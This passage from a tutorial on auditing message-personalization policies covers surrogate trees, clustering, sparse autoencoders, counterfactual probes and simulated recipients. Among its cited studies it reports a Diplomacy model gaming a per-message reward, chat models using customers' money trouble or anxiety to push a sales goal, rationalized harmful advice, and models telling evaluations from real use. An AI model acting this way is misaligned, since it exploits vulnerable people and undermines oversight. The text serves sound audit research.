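Real policies have more features, and their weights are easy to misread. The same effect has a smaller weight when the feature is measured in days than in weeks, so the auditor should multiply each weight by the range over which its feature usually varies. If two features rise and fall together, such as days since the last workout and number of ignored messages, the bandit may split the effect between them, so that neither weight looks large. It is safer to run the policy on a sample of real recipients, change the features together in realistic ways, and see which message scores highest.

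An auditor also needs to know each weight's margin of error. In a regression on the exercise trial's 941 ratings, Song and colleagues estimated how people's confidence about exercising affected their opinion of each message type. For each extra point of confidence on a 100-point scale, ratings of social comparison fell by 0.0095 relative to ratings of self-monitoring. A 50-point difference in confidence would therefore shift the relative rating by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, but chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in ten. A bandit that used this estimate to send social comparison to less confident people would be singling them out on weak evidence, and an auditor who took the weight at face value would overstate how much the policy had learned about them.

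When a language model chooses the message, there are no such weights, but its instructions may state a targeting rule. The prompt in Song and colleagues' trial linked loss framing with people who focus on avoiding risks. If loss messages had clustered among those people, an auditor should have suspected the prompt as the cause before suspecting the training.

### Imitating a complex policy with a small tree

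Some bandits are too complicated to interpret directly. *BFTS* (2026) describes one that predicts responses by adding up the outputs of many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. The paper tested it on data from a trial of Drink Less, an app for adults at risk of hazardous drinking. The trial varied the wording of push notifications sent to 349 people over 30 days. The reward was whether the person opened the app within an hour, and the features included age, days since download, a score from an alcohol screening questionnaire and an identifier for each person. Such a policy could tailor its wording to the severity of someone's drinking, and an auditor could not detect this by inspecting any single weight.

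An auditor can approximate such a policy with a *surrogate tree*, a small decision tree trained to imitate it. The auditor takes a large sample of real situations, records the probability that the policy would use the tactic in each, and fits a tree with perhaps three or four levels of questions to predict that probability. One branch might predict an 85% chance of a pressing message when the user has been inactive for more than five days and it is after 9 p.m. The auditor then tests the tree on situations it wasn't trained on to measure its *fidelity*, or how closely it matches the policy.

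Predicting probabilities is better than predicting single choices, because a policy that explores can choose differently in the same situation. If it has a 70% chance of pressing a lapsed user, two independent draws will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so even a perfect imitation would score poorly if judged by how often its choices matched the policy's.

How faithful the tree must be depends on its use. If the auditor uses it only to choose which groups to examine, a rough tree is good enough, because the auditor can then count the messages those groups received in the log. If the auditor finds nothing there, only an afternoon's work is lost.

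Fidelity matters much more if the tree itself is the evidence. Suppose it predicts pressure in 70% of messages to lapsed users and 30% of messages to active users, and its predictions are off by 15 percentage points on average in each group. The policy's real gap between the groups could then be from 10 to 70 points. With an average error of 5 points, the gap could be from 30 to 50 points.

A tree should meet the highest standard when a company offers it as proof that its policy does *not* single people out. For example, a policy might threaten 2% of recipients with loss in 90% of their messages and never threaten anyone else. If everyone gets equally many messages, a tree that predicts no threats for anyone is off by only 1.8 percentage points on average, but by 90 points for the threatened recipients. The largest 2% of its errors would identify those people. An auditor should therefore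 ask for the situations where the tree's predictions were furthest from the policy's, and look at what the recipients in them have in common.

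## Grouping messages to find tactics nobody has named

With a codebook, an auditor can count only the tactics that someone thought to include. When a language model writes the messages, the auditor has to search thousands of different texts for any others without knowing what to look for.

Training can also produce habits that are hard to predict from the reward. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model trained with RL to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The model received a small reward for each message it sent to another player, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, although it received no reward for them.

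Suppose the invented fitness app now uses a language model to write its reminders and trains it on whether users open them. One reminder reads "Maya and Tom trained this morning. Your mat is still rolled up." Nothing in it suggests that Maya and Tom will notice if the reader skips a workout, so coders wouldn't count it as social pressure. If it works, it's probably because it makes the reader feel left out, and the codebook has no entry for that.

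### From messages to clusters

The search needs two sets of messages for the same recipients, one from the optimized system and one from a baseline. For a model that writes text, the baseline is usually a copy saved before it was trained on responses and given the same instructions. If the system writes several drafts and sends the one with the most predicted clicks, the auditor can compare the chosen drafts with drafts picked at random.

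For the fitness app, the auditor takes 40,000 logged situations, each from a different person, and has both systems write one message per situation. These messages don't have to be sent to anyone. The auditor uses half of the people for the search and sets the other half aside to test the findings.

Next, a program masks details that have nothing to do with tactics. "Maya" becomes FRIEND and the name of a running shoe becomes PRODUCT. Otherwise, messages about the same shoe would tend to end up in the same group even if they used different tactics. The masks should preserve relationships, because if friends and coaches both became NAME, the auditor could no longer tell a message about absent friends from one about a disappointed coach.

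A model then turns each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (often more than a thousand) chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Clustering* groups messages with similar embeddings. One common method starts with a set number of centre points, for example 200, assigns each message to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its messages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The auditor clusters both sets of messages together, without labels showing which system wrote them.

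Two people and a language model then describe each cluster after reading a random sample of its messages and some from neighbouring clusters. They shouldn't know which system wrote which message either. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such descriptions by asking a language model to assign each text to a cluster using only the descriptions, then counting how many texts it matched to their original cluster. For solutions to maths problems, the model correctly matched 98% of the texts from a cluster about counting objects, but only 42% of those from a cluster about time, distance and speed.

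Finally, the auditor assigns each of the messages set aside to its nearest centre and compares the two systems. Suppose that one cluster, described as "contrasts friends' activity with the reader's absence", contains 6% of the 20,000 optimized messages and 1.5% of the 20,000 baseline messages. The standard error of the gap is

√[(0.060 × 0.940 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 20,000] ≈ 0.0019,

or 0.19 percentage points. The gap of 4.5 points is about 24 times that, so chance can't explain it.

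The optimized system therefore writes this kind of message four times as often as the baseline. This difference doesn't show that the contrast is exploitative or that it gets people to open the app. The auditor should write a codebook entry for the contrast, including near misses, and measure how well coders agree on it. Rewriting messages with and without the contrast can then test whether the system favours the contrast itself.

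### Correcting for 200 tests

The friends cluster was one of 200. Even if the two systems wrote exactly alike, testing every cluster at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms (200 × 0.05).

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each cluster needs a *p-value* below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the systems used the cluster equally often. This threshold keeps the chance of one or more false alarms to at most 5%. It raises the required gap from about 2 standard errors to about 3.7, and the friends cluster's gap is well above that. A cluster of average size, with 0.5% of baseline messages, would need about 0.8% of optimized messages to pass.

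The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1 / 200, the second with 0.05 × 2 / 200, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then keeps that cluster and every one ranked above it. On average, at most 5% of the clusters kept this way are false alarms, provided that the tests are independent or depend on one another only in certain ways. For example, the five smallest p-values might be:

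| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.00020 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.00060 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.00150 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |

If none of the other 195 clusters is within its limit, Bonferroni keeps two clusters and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an auditor who will check every candidate anyway, but Bonferroni is safer for a cluster that the findings will cite as evidence.

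An average rate of 5% still allows a much higher rate in any single audit. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents methods for testing around 10,000 text features at once while limiting the chance of *k* or more false alarms, with *k* fixed in advance. With *k* set to 3, an auditor could say there is at most a 5% chance that three or more of the listed differences are false. The methods use resampling to account for overlap between features, so they miss fewer real differences than a correction designed for the worst case.

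None of these corrections helps if the auditor keeps changing the number of clusters until the test data show a significant result. The auditor should make all such choices on the search half. The auditor can also use that half to pick ten promising clusters and test only those on the other half, which raises the Bonferroni limit to 0.005. To check for false alarms, the auditor can run the whole procedure on two samples from the baseline system, where any difference it finds must be one.

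### Learning features with a sparse autoencoder

Clustering puts each message in one group, but a single message can mention a streak, a friend and a deadline. A *sparse autoencoder* describes each text by several features at once. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a few parts:

embedding ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here b is a fixed starting point, and each d is a list of numbers that the network learns. Each z measures how strongly the text shows that feature. There may be a thousand or more features, but only a handful can have a nonzero z for any one text. This limit pushes each feature towards a single recognizable idea, such as "mentions a friend".

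Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use a sparse autoencoder to find what in a text predicts an outcome. After training the autoencoder, they fit a regression that predicts the outcome from all the features, with a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero. They adjust the penalty until a chosen number of features, such as 20, remain. For each of these, a language model reads texts that show the feature strongly and texts that show it weakly, and proposes a name for the difference. It does this three times, and they keep the name that best separates a fresh sample of such texts. Finally, a model marks which held-out texts fit each name, and a second regression tests whether those marks still predict the outcome.

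They tried this on pairs of Upworthy headlines for the same story, to predict which got more clicks. Of the 20 named features, 15 predicted clicks in 4,400 held-out pairs after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 1 of 20 from a method that clusters embeddings and 3 from one that prompts a language model with examples. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, as did those about embarrassing situations or confrontations with offensive behaviour. Headlines with a question for the reader or an appeal to collective responsibility got fewer. Robertson and colleagues had found that negative words raise clicks, and these features indicate more precisely which kinds of negativity do so.

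An auditor can run the method with either of two outcome variables. Coding optimized messages as 1 and baseline messages as 0 produces a list of features that training changed. Coding opened messages as 1 and unopened messages as 0 produces a list of features that get responses. Features on both lists deserve attention first. But the second list is reliable only if the messages were sent to recipients at random, because an ordinary log also reflects whom the policy chose to send them to.

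A simpler option is to calculate, for each feature, what share of the messages containing it came from the optimized system, and rank the features by that share. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) similarly ranks features by how a news classifier labels the articles that contain them. Some of the five PhD students who tried the paper's tool found that short snippets didn't give enough context to understand a feature, so auditors should read whole messages.

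Sparse autoencoders have done less well at detecting things that researchers can already name. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy. They added classifiers built on autoencoder features to five standard methods and used validation data to pick the best method for each task. They picked an autoencoder classifier for 14 tasks, but average accuracy on new data was slightly lower than with the five standard methods alone. The autoencoder classifiers also had no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

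Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these results are compatible, because the tools are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. A rebuilt embedding contains less information than the original, which is a disadvantage when the concept is already known. Discovery depends on having a manageable list of precise candidates. Two of the lead authors also developed the headline method, so they aren't neutral, but their practical advice is sound. Once a search has produced a name for a tactic, the auditor should label messages for that tactic directly and stop using the autoencoder's numbers.

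### Asking a language model for the differences

We can ask a language model how the two sets of messages differ, but it can process only a limited number at a time, and the differences it finds can depend on their order. Jiang, Sun and colleagues planted ten texts with an odd combination of features, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 others. A language model found the pattern in some shufflings of the texts and missed it in others, while the autoencoder method recovered it. When the researchers compared the outputs of different chatbots, autoencoders also found larger differences than a language model did, at one-eighth to one-half of the cost.

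In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful procedure that works better. They had a language model list the differences within each pair of answers to the same prompt, then clustered those differences and summarized each cluster. They tested the summaries on 500 new prompts with two measures. *Frequency* is how often the described behaviour appears in either answer, and *accuracy* is how often, when the behaviour appears, the summary is right about which model showed it. If no recipient got such a message from both systems, the fitness app's friends cluster would have a frequency of 7.5% and an accuracy of 80%.

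On these measures, the language model did about as well as an autoencoder, but its descriptions were more abstract. For one chatbot, the language model's output included "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters. For the fitness app, a language model might describe messages as making people feel left out, while an autoencoder might pick up the phrase "without you". The description is closer to a tactic, but the phrase is easier to count, so it makes sense to run both methods.

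Both methods also missed that one of the models had learned to assume its user was a woman. Few of the test prompts could have revealed this assumption. A messaging audit has the same weakness. If 2% of recipients get a tactic in a tenth of their messages, it appears in about 40 of 20,000 messages. The average cluster has 100 messages, so those 40 would probably be absorbed into a larger cluster. The auditor should therefore repeat the search within the groups of recipients that seem most vulnerable.

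### Clusters that follow the topic

Embeddings capture what a text is about more readily than how it tries to persuade. When Jiang, Sun and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to maths problems, ordinary embeddings grouped them by content, such as money or travel times. Embeddings computed with an instruction to group by reasoning style did much the same. The team got groups based on style only when they clustered on autoencoder features whose names related to reasoning. Solutions in one group explained their steps with "so" and "since", while those in another used "First" and "Then". An auditor could likewise cluster messages on features related to emotion, obligation and other people, although choosing the features brings back some of the auditor's own expectations.

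Topic clusters can hide a tactic completely. With 20 clusters instead of 200, the fitness app's messages contrasting friends with the reader might end up in one large cluster with friendly invitations to join a group run. Suppose invitations make up 10% of baseline messages and 5.5% of optimized ones, while contrasts make up 1.5% and 6%. The combined cluster then holds 11.5% of each system's messages, so its size doesn't change, even though the share of contrasts within it rises from 13% to 52%.

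Conversely, a topic can look like a meaningful difference. In speeches to the US Congress, mentions of national parks help predict a speaker's party, mainly because some states have more public land than others. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, use this example to argue for searching within groups of similar texts. One of their methods subtracts each group's average from both the features and the outcome, so that only differences within groups count. It also gives extra weight to texts in small groups. They tested it by planting differences in summaries of bills. When the relevant topics were rare, its findings scored 0.73 for similarity to the planted differences, compared with 0.39 for a search that ignored the groups. Prompting a language model scored below 0.1, even when the prompt listed each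 text's group.

This method assumes that a difference runs in the same direction in every group, so it can miss a tactic that training makes more common among lapsed users and less common among active ones. Xu and colleagues handle such reversals with a second method that weights each feature separately in each group. It scored 0.60, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary search, but it did poorly when the relevant groups were rare.

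### Names that claim too much

The embarrassment feature in the Upworthy results shows how easily a name can mislead. Its full name refers to situations or behaviours that evoke discomfort or embarrassment. These occur in the story, and the headline may not shame its reader at all. An auditor who shortened the name to "uses shame" would be claiming something the data don't support.

A feature can also respond to a narrower range of text than its name suggests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. When a new text failed to activate the feature, people usually judged it indistinguishable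 from the originals. A feature named "guilt about letting someone down" might therefore respond to messages about letting down a coach but miss similar ones about teammates.

Movva and colleagues derived a limit on how far a name can stray from its feature. Suppose that messages with a feature are 15 percentage points more likely to come from the optimized system. A name is useful to the extent that the messages it fits show a similar gap. For features and names that apply to few texts, the two gaps can differ by at most roughly

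1 − the lower of precision and recall,

where precision is the share of messages fitting the name that have the feature, and recall is the share of messages with the feature that fit the name. If both are 90%, the gap for the name is at least about 5 points. At 80%, nothing guarantees any gap at all, so the auditor has to measure it on held-out messages.

Experts' approval of a name doesn't show that it describes what training changed. Three developers of the Diplomacy system rated 90% of the hypotheses from language-model summaries as helpful. Yan, Yu and colleagues then tested whether each hypothesis helped a model tell which of two excerpts came from later in training. Only 3 of the 14 summary hypotheses helped significantly, compared with 26 of 29 groups of related autoencoder features. With human readers, accuracy rose for 1 of 6 summary hypotheses and 7 of 12 feature groups, though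 there were only about 15 answers per hypothesis. Auditors can run the same test with pairs of messages, one from each system. If a name doesn't help readers pick out the optimized message, it probably doesn't describe what training changed.

### Features that change between runs

Clustering starts from random centres and an autoencoder starts from random weights, so running either again can give different groups or features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found more stability than earlier work had suggested. In autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in each of five larger versions. But autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared only 26% to 59% of their features, so one trained on a lender's messages may not represent a charity's messages well.

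The auditor should run the search several times and record which candidate tactics recur. A candidate that appears only once may still be real, and coders can check by reading the messages. Their count of messages that use the tactic also replaces the cluster's share of messages, which depends on where a run happened to draw its boundaries. The greater danger is that a tactic appears in no run, so nobody looks for it.

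### Pressure spread over several messages

All of these methods would miss pressure that builds up across messages, as in the fitness app's week of reminders, if they were applied to single messages. The auditor has to treat each person's series as one text, including the dates and which messages the person ignored. To get a comparable series from the baseline system, the auditor can give both systems the same history of opened and ignored messages at each step. This shows how each system would escalate in response to the same behaviour, but real recipients might have behaved differently if they had received the baseline messages.

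A single embedding of a long series of messages tends to blur its details, and many tools accept only short texts. Yan, Yu and colleagues split each Diplomacy game into overlapping chunks for the autoencoder, which found local habits such as issuing ultimatums and using imperial titles. To find longer patterns, they had a language model summarize each game, then summarize the summaries from each stage of training. Those summaries showed a growing focus on opposing Germany, which the autoencoder largely missed.

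Most of the hypotheses from these summaries then failed the test with excerpts. But each excerpt was only 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words), too short to show a strategy that develops over a whole game. For the same reason, coders who check whether a messaging system escalates need to see the whole series of messages, including the gaps between them.

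## Changing one thing at a time in the message or the recipient

The fitness app's trained model often contrasts friends' activity with the reader's absence, but those messages also name a friend, and the model may favour them for the name rather than the contrast. Lapsed users get more pressure than active users, but they may also be older or use the app later in the day. Counting messages can't easily separate these explanations, because real messages and real people differ in many ways at once.

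In a *counterfactual probe*, the auditor changes one feature and records how the policy's choice changes. In a *message probe*, the auditor rewrites a text to remove the shame, keeps everything else the same, and compares how the policy scores the two versions. In a *recipient probe*, the auditor keeps the message options fixed and changes one fact about the recipient, such as days since last use, a recent hardship or a sign of loneliness. For both, the auditor must be able to run the policy on invented inputs, but nobody has to receive the messages.

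### Rewriting the message

The average effect of a tactic on the policy's score is

(1/n) × Σ [S(xᵢ, message with the tactic) − S(xᵢ, same message without it)]

where xᵢ is the recipient and moment in case i, and S is the score, such as the predicted chance of an open. A positive result means that the tactic raises the score.

This works for systems that take the text as input, such as Kuaishou's click predictor. Many bandits represent a template only by an identifier, so a reworded template is a new option with no history. The auditor would then need a live experiment in which the app randomly sends one version or the other.

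Changing only the tactic is hard because auditors will usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to change length, tone and fluency too. To demonstrate the problem, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel had lowered the score by 2 points.

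Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the original feature, and they compare the two rewrites, both of which have corrected spelling. The second rewrite of that review began with a vowel again and still scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the team added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

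Here is the same procedure on an invented reminder:

| Version | Text | Predicted chance of an open |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with shame | "another day on sofa?? some people just dont have it in them. 20 min workout ready" | 5.0% |
| Rewrite, without shame | "Another day on the sofa? Everyone needs a rest. Your 20-minute workout is ready." | 5.2% |
| Rewrite of the rewrite, with shame | "Another day on the sofa? Some people never get up. Your 20-minute workout is ready." | 5.7% |

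Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that shame lowers the prediction by 0.2 percentage points. Comparing the two rewrites instead suggests that shame raises it by 0.5 points and that the original's careless spelling had hidden this effect.

When a message starts without shame, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. RATE computes separate averages for messages that started with shame and those that didn't. The first average shows how much of the messages' scores depends on shame, and the second shows whether adding shame would raise their scores. The two averages can differ, so an audit should report both.

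The method assumes that side effects are the same, on average, whether the rewrite adds or removes the tactic. The invented pair violates this assumption because the gentle version leaves out the shame but also reassures the reader. If reassurance lowers opens, part of the 0.5 points comes from the reassurance. A neutral replacement such as "Today is day three of your plan" would test whether it does. A rewriting model with safety training might also add shame less fluently than it removes it. The method also assumes that side effects add to the score without changing how much the tactic matters. This would fail if, for instance, shame worked only in short messages and the rewriter made every message long.

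The instructions given to the rewriter need testing too. Some of the texts that Reber and colleagues used were questions, and the model often answered them instead of rewriting them. Many reminders are questions, so the same could happen in an audit. The tactic also has to make sense in the message. The model produced "annoyingly the same size" when asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative. Adding guilt to a receipt or a password reset would probably give equally odd results.

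*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to reduce such failures. The method checks whether a feature applies to a text, finds the relevant passage, and makes a minimal edit. Two language models then score the rewrite from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and preserving the rest. In an audit, human coders should also check a sample without knowing which version is the original. Rewriting is cheap enough to leave money for this check. In 2024, rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

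A tactic can raise a message's score without changing which message people receive. If the best competing message in the table's example had a predicted open rate of 5.5%, the policy would pick the reminder with shame (5.7%) but not without it (5.2%). If the competing message were at 6%, the policy would pick it either way. The auditor should also record how often removing the tactic changes which message the policy picks.

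### Changing the recipient

For a recipient probe, the average effect is

(1/n) × Σ [P(tactic | xᵢ with the fact changed) − P(tactic | xᵢ without the change)]

where P is the probability that the policy picks a message using the tactic. The list of eligible messages must be the same on both sides, or the probe will partly measure the eligibility rules.

Suppose the auditor takes 2,000 logged cases from the fitness app, all with the same ten eligible templates, and makes two copies of each. In one pair, both profiles describe a 34-year-old at 7 p.m. on a Tuesday who has ignored two recent messages. The only difference is the lapse field, which records one day since the last workout in one copy and 12 days in the other. The auditor runs the policy on every copy, then repeats the test with age as the only difference:

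| Field changed | Average probability of a pressing template | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Days since last workout, from 1 to 12 | 0.30 → 0.68 | +0.38 |
| Age, from 25 to 60 | 0.46 → 0.47 | +0.01 |

In the app's log, pressing templates made up 30% of messages to active users and 70% of messages to lapsed users. Changing only the lapse field in the probe reproduces almost all of that 40-point gap. The gap therefore comes mostly from the policy's use of that field rather than from other differences between the two groups.

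The result doesn't establish that lapsed users are worse off, since some may resent the message, some ignore it, and a few may be glad of it. The probe also doesn't show whether the policy learned this rule from responses or an engineer wrote it.

The small average effect of age does not rule out that the system exploits age, because opposite effects can cancel out. If being older raised the probability of pressure by 12 points for half of the cases and lowered it by 10 for the rest, the average would still be +1. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) audited X by changing accounts' visible age, gender or location while keeping their behaviour the same. The average effects on the content shown were mostly close to zero, but individual types of user showed about twice as many significant effects as chance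 would produce, in different directions. An auditor should therefore look at the spread of the 2,000 differences as well as their mean.

### When the policy writes its own text

An auditor can get the probability of each choice directly from a template policy. With a language model, no one can tell whether a message uses guilt until it is written, and the next message may be different, so the auditor has to sample the model repeatedly and have coders label the results.

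Sampling many profiles a few times each gives a better estimate of an average effect than sampling a few profiles many times. Suppose guilt appears in 20% of messages for one version of a profile and 30% for the other. Twenty messages per version of a single profile give a standard error of about 14 percentage points, larger than the 10-point gap. Two messages per version for each of 500 profiles give roughly 2 points. To rule out a tactic for a particular profile, the auditor needs as many messages from that profile as the earlier sampling formula requires, such as 149 for a tactic that appears in 2% of them.

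*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a very large recipient probe on 15 language models playing companies' chat assistants. In one scenario, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The team first had each model choose 20 times per scenario without a sales goal, and kept only the scenarios where it clearly preferred one option. They then told it to promote the other. The customer's message came in matched versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now."

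To measure targeting, they subtracted one difference from another:

targeting = (V with goal − V without goal) − (C with goal − C without goal)

V is the share of replies, when the customer disclosed a vulnerability, that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. C is the same share for the matched control sentence. Among nine open models with an openly stated goal, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble, 6.7 for anxiety, close to zero for having nobody to ask, and −3.4 for knowing little about the subject. With GPT-5.4-mini, targeting for money trouble was also negative, at −6.7 points.

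A negative figure means that the goal raised exploitation more for the control sentence than for the vulnerable one. For instance, a salesman can use "money is not an issue" as a reason to sell the expensive option. The model may still have exploited people, so an audit should report all four shares as well as the result.

In this study, the pressure came from a goal stated in the prompt. For a model trained on responses, an auditor can compare messages from before and after training instead of messages written without and with the goal. Suppose the share of the fitness app's messages that use guilt rises from 9% to 24% for people whose profile says they live alone, and from 8% to 12% for people who live with family. Targeting of people who live alone has then grown by (24 − 9) − (12 − 8) = 11 percentage points.

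The control sentence is needed because a model may react to any personal detail. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic answers and repeated them with 20 different sets of user information. The sycophancy was a general tendency in 57.8% of cases and specific to a profile in only 5.5%. An auditor who compared a lonely user with an empty profile could easily mistake the general tendency for a profile-specific one.

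Coding errors can also distort the comparison. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained detectors to find exploitation in the open models' replies. The detectors missed 15% to 29% of it when the customer was vulnerable, but only 8% to 16% in the control versions. Sympathetic replies also mention the customer's situation, which may make exploitation harder to spot. Suppose the true rates of exploitation are 20% for the vulnerable version and 10% for the control, and a detector misses a quarter of the first and a tenth of the second. The measured rates would be 15% and 9%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 6. The auditor should measure the coder's errors separately for each version of the profile.

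Asking the model why it treated two people differently is a poor substitute for these tests. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning for otherwise identical users, one of whom had traits suggesting dependence on the chatbot. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Simulated recipients

To test whether a policy gets harsher each time someone ignores its messages, the auditor needs a recipient who reacts over several days. A second language model can simulate this recipient, opening some messages, ignoring others and perhaps replying. Simulation is cheap and harms nobody, so an auditor can try thousands of combinations of personality and circumstance.

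Simulated people respond to pressure differently from real ones. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used arguments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models played the original posters and agreed only slightly with the real ones (Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18). Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 41.7% of the time and the models 24.3%, but only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were purely emotional, so the size of that gap is uncertain. If it holds for guilt and fear, a simulated recipient would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

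Using several simulators doesn't solve this, because the models agreed with one another much more than with the people. The wording of the task also affects the results. All eight models became harder to persuade when Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer.

Simulated customers are also too well behaved. When GPT-4o played the customer in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49% of its turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of real people's turns. Tests with such recipients might never include the curt reply or long silence that would trigger a messaging policy's harshest messages.

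Simulators are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a shopping assistant's success with simulated and real customers. The average error was 11.7 percentage points for US speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the customer moved the assistant's success rate by up to 9 points. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating AI assistants over several turns. But simulating a recipient's susceptibility to shame is a different task from evaluating an assistant's usefulness. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tested something closer to susceptibility, whether people would rely on an AI answer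 before seeing all of it, and found that its simulated users couldn't replace human measurements.

Changing one trait of a simulated recipient can also change others. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that changing a simulated user's appetite for risk also changed which colour of phone case it chose. Telling the model that the user had no colour preference didn't fix this. In 38% to 76% of 477 test settings, depending on the model, an unrelated choice still shifted noticeably. Stating a definite preference cut that to under 4%. In a messaging audit, describing a simulated person as lonely might also make them quicker to reply, and the policy would then be responding to both changes.

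The best remedy is to use real reactions where possible. The auditor can take a logged series of opens and non-responses, attach it to two profiles that differ only in loneliness, and see what the policy sends to each. To test escalation, the auditor can keep the profile the same and change the reactions. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) uses a similar design. Several bots first watch the same videos, then one continues with a real user's history while the others follow simple rules.

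Simulators are still useful for finding sequences that nobody thought to test, which the auditor can then check against real histories. If some messages in the log were sent at random, the auditor can also compare the simulator's open rate for each tactic with real people's, and reject the simulator if the two sets of rates put the tactics in a different order.

### Impossible profiles and duplicated facts

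If the auditor changes a user's days since the last workout to 12 but leaves "four workouts this week" in the record, the profile is impossible. The training data contained no such profile, so the policy's choice may be arbitrary. Similarly, the message "Your friends trained today" makes no sense for a user with no friends in the app.

Starting from real logged cases avoids many of these contradictions. The auditor should then update any fields that depend by definition on the one changed, such as the weekly count, and discard a pair if no real recipient resembles the altered copy. Another option is to compare real recipients with each other instead of with altered copies. The recommender tool in *Interactive Counterfactual Exploration of Algorithmic Harms in Recommender Systems* (2024) finds users who are as similar as possible except in the fact of interest. Matched people will still differ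 slightly, but the auditor can list every difference that the policy could observe.

Real cases also help when a language model might recognize a test. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. OpenAI ran a detector that classified at least 98.9% of traditional safety tests as evaluations but only 5.4% of real conversations, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). It flagged replayed conversations at rates much closer to the rate for real ones. For a messaging model, the auditor can replay the logged prompt with one fact changed.

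Several fields can also carry the same information. Changing age from 25 to 60 barely affected the fitness app's policy, but the app may also record a preference for low-impact workouts and a large text size on the phone. If changing all three together raises the probability of pressure from 0.46 to 0.58, the policy pressures older people more even though it hardly uses the age field, and deleting that field would change almost nothing.

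An auditor should therefore change one field alone to see whether the policy uses it, and also change the related fields together to see how the policy would treat a realistic person of that kind. The second test is essential for hardship and loneliness, which an app seldom records directly but which a cancelled subscription or repeated use at 3 a.m. may reveal.

### A policy that changes during the test

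A bandit that updates every hour may have a different policy by the afternoon. If the auditor tests active profiles in the morning and lapsed profiles later, a general rise in pressure during the day will look like targeting of lapsed users. The company should freeze a copy of the policy for the test. With a language model, that means keeping the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings the same throughout.

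The copy must also be cut off from training. Otherwise the system would wait two hours for an open that can't happen, record every probe as a failure, and learn that the messages it picked for these invented people don't work.

If the company can't freeze the policy, the auditor should run both copies of each pair moments apart, in random order. Running the same 200 unchanged cases at the start and end will show how much the policy changed. If the average probability of pressure in those cases rises by 5 percentage points, the auditor can't treat probes from the first and last hours as tests of the same policy.

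## Auditing from outside with test accounts and collected messages

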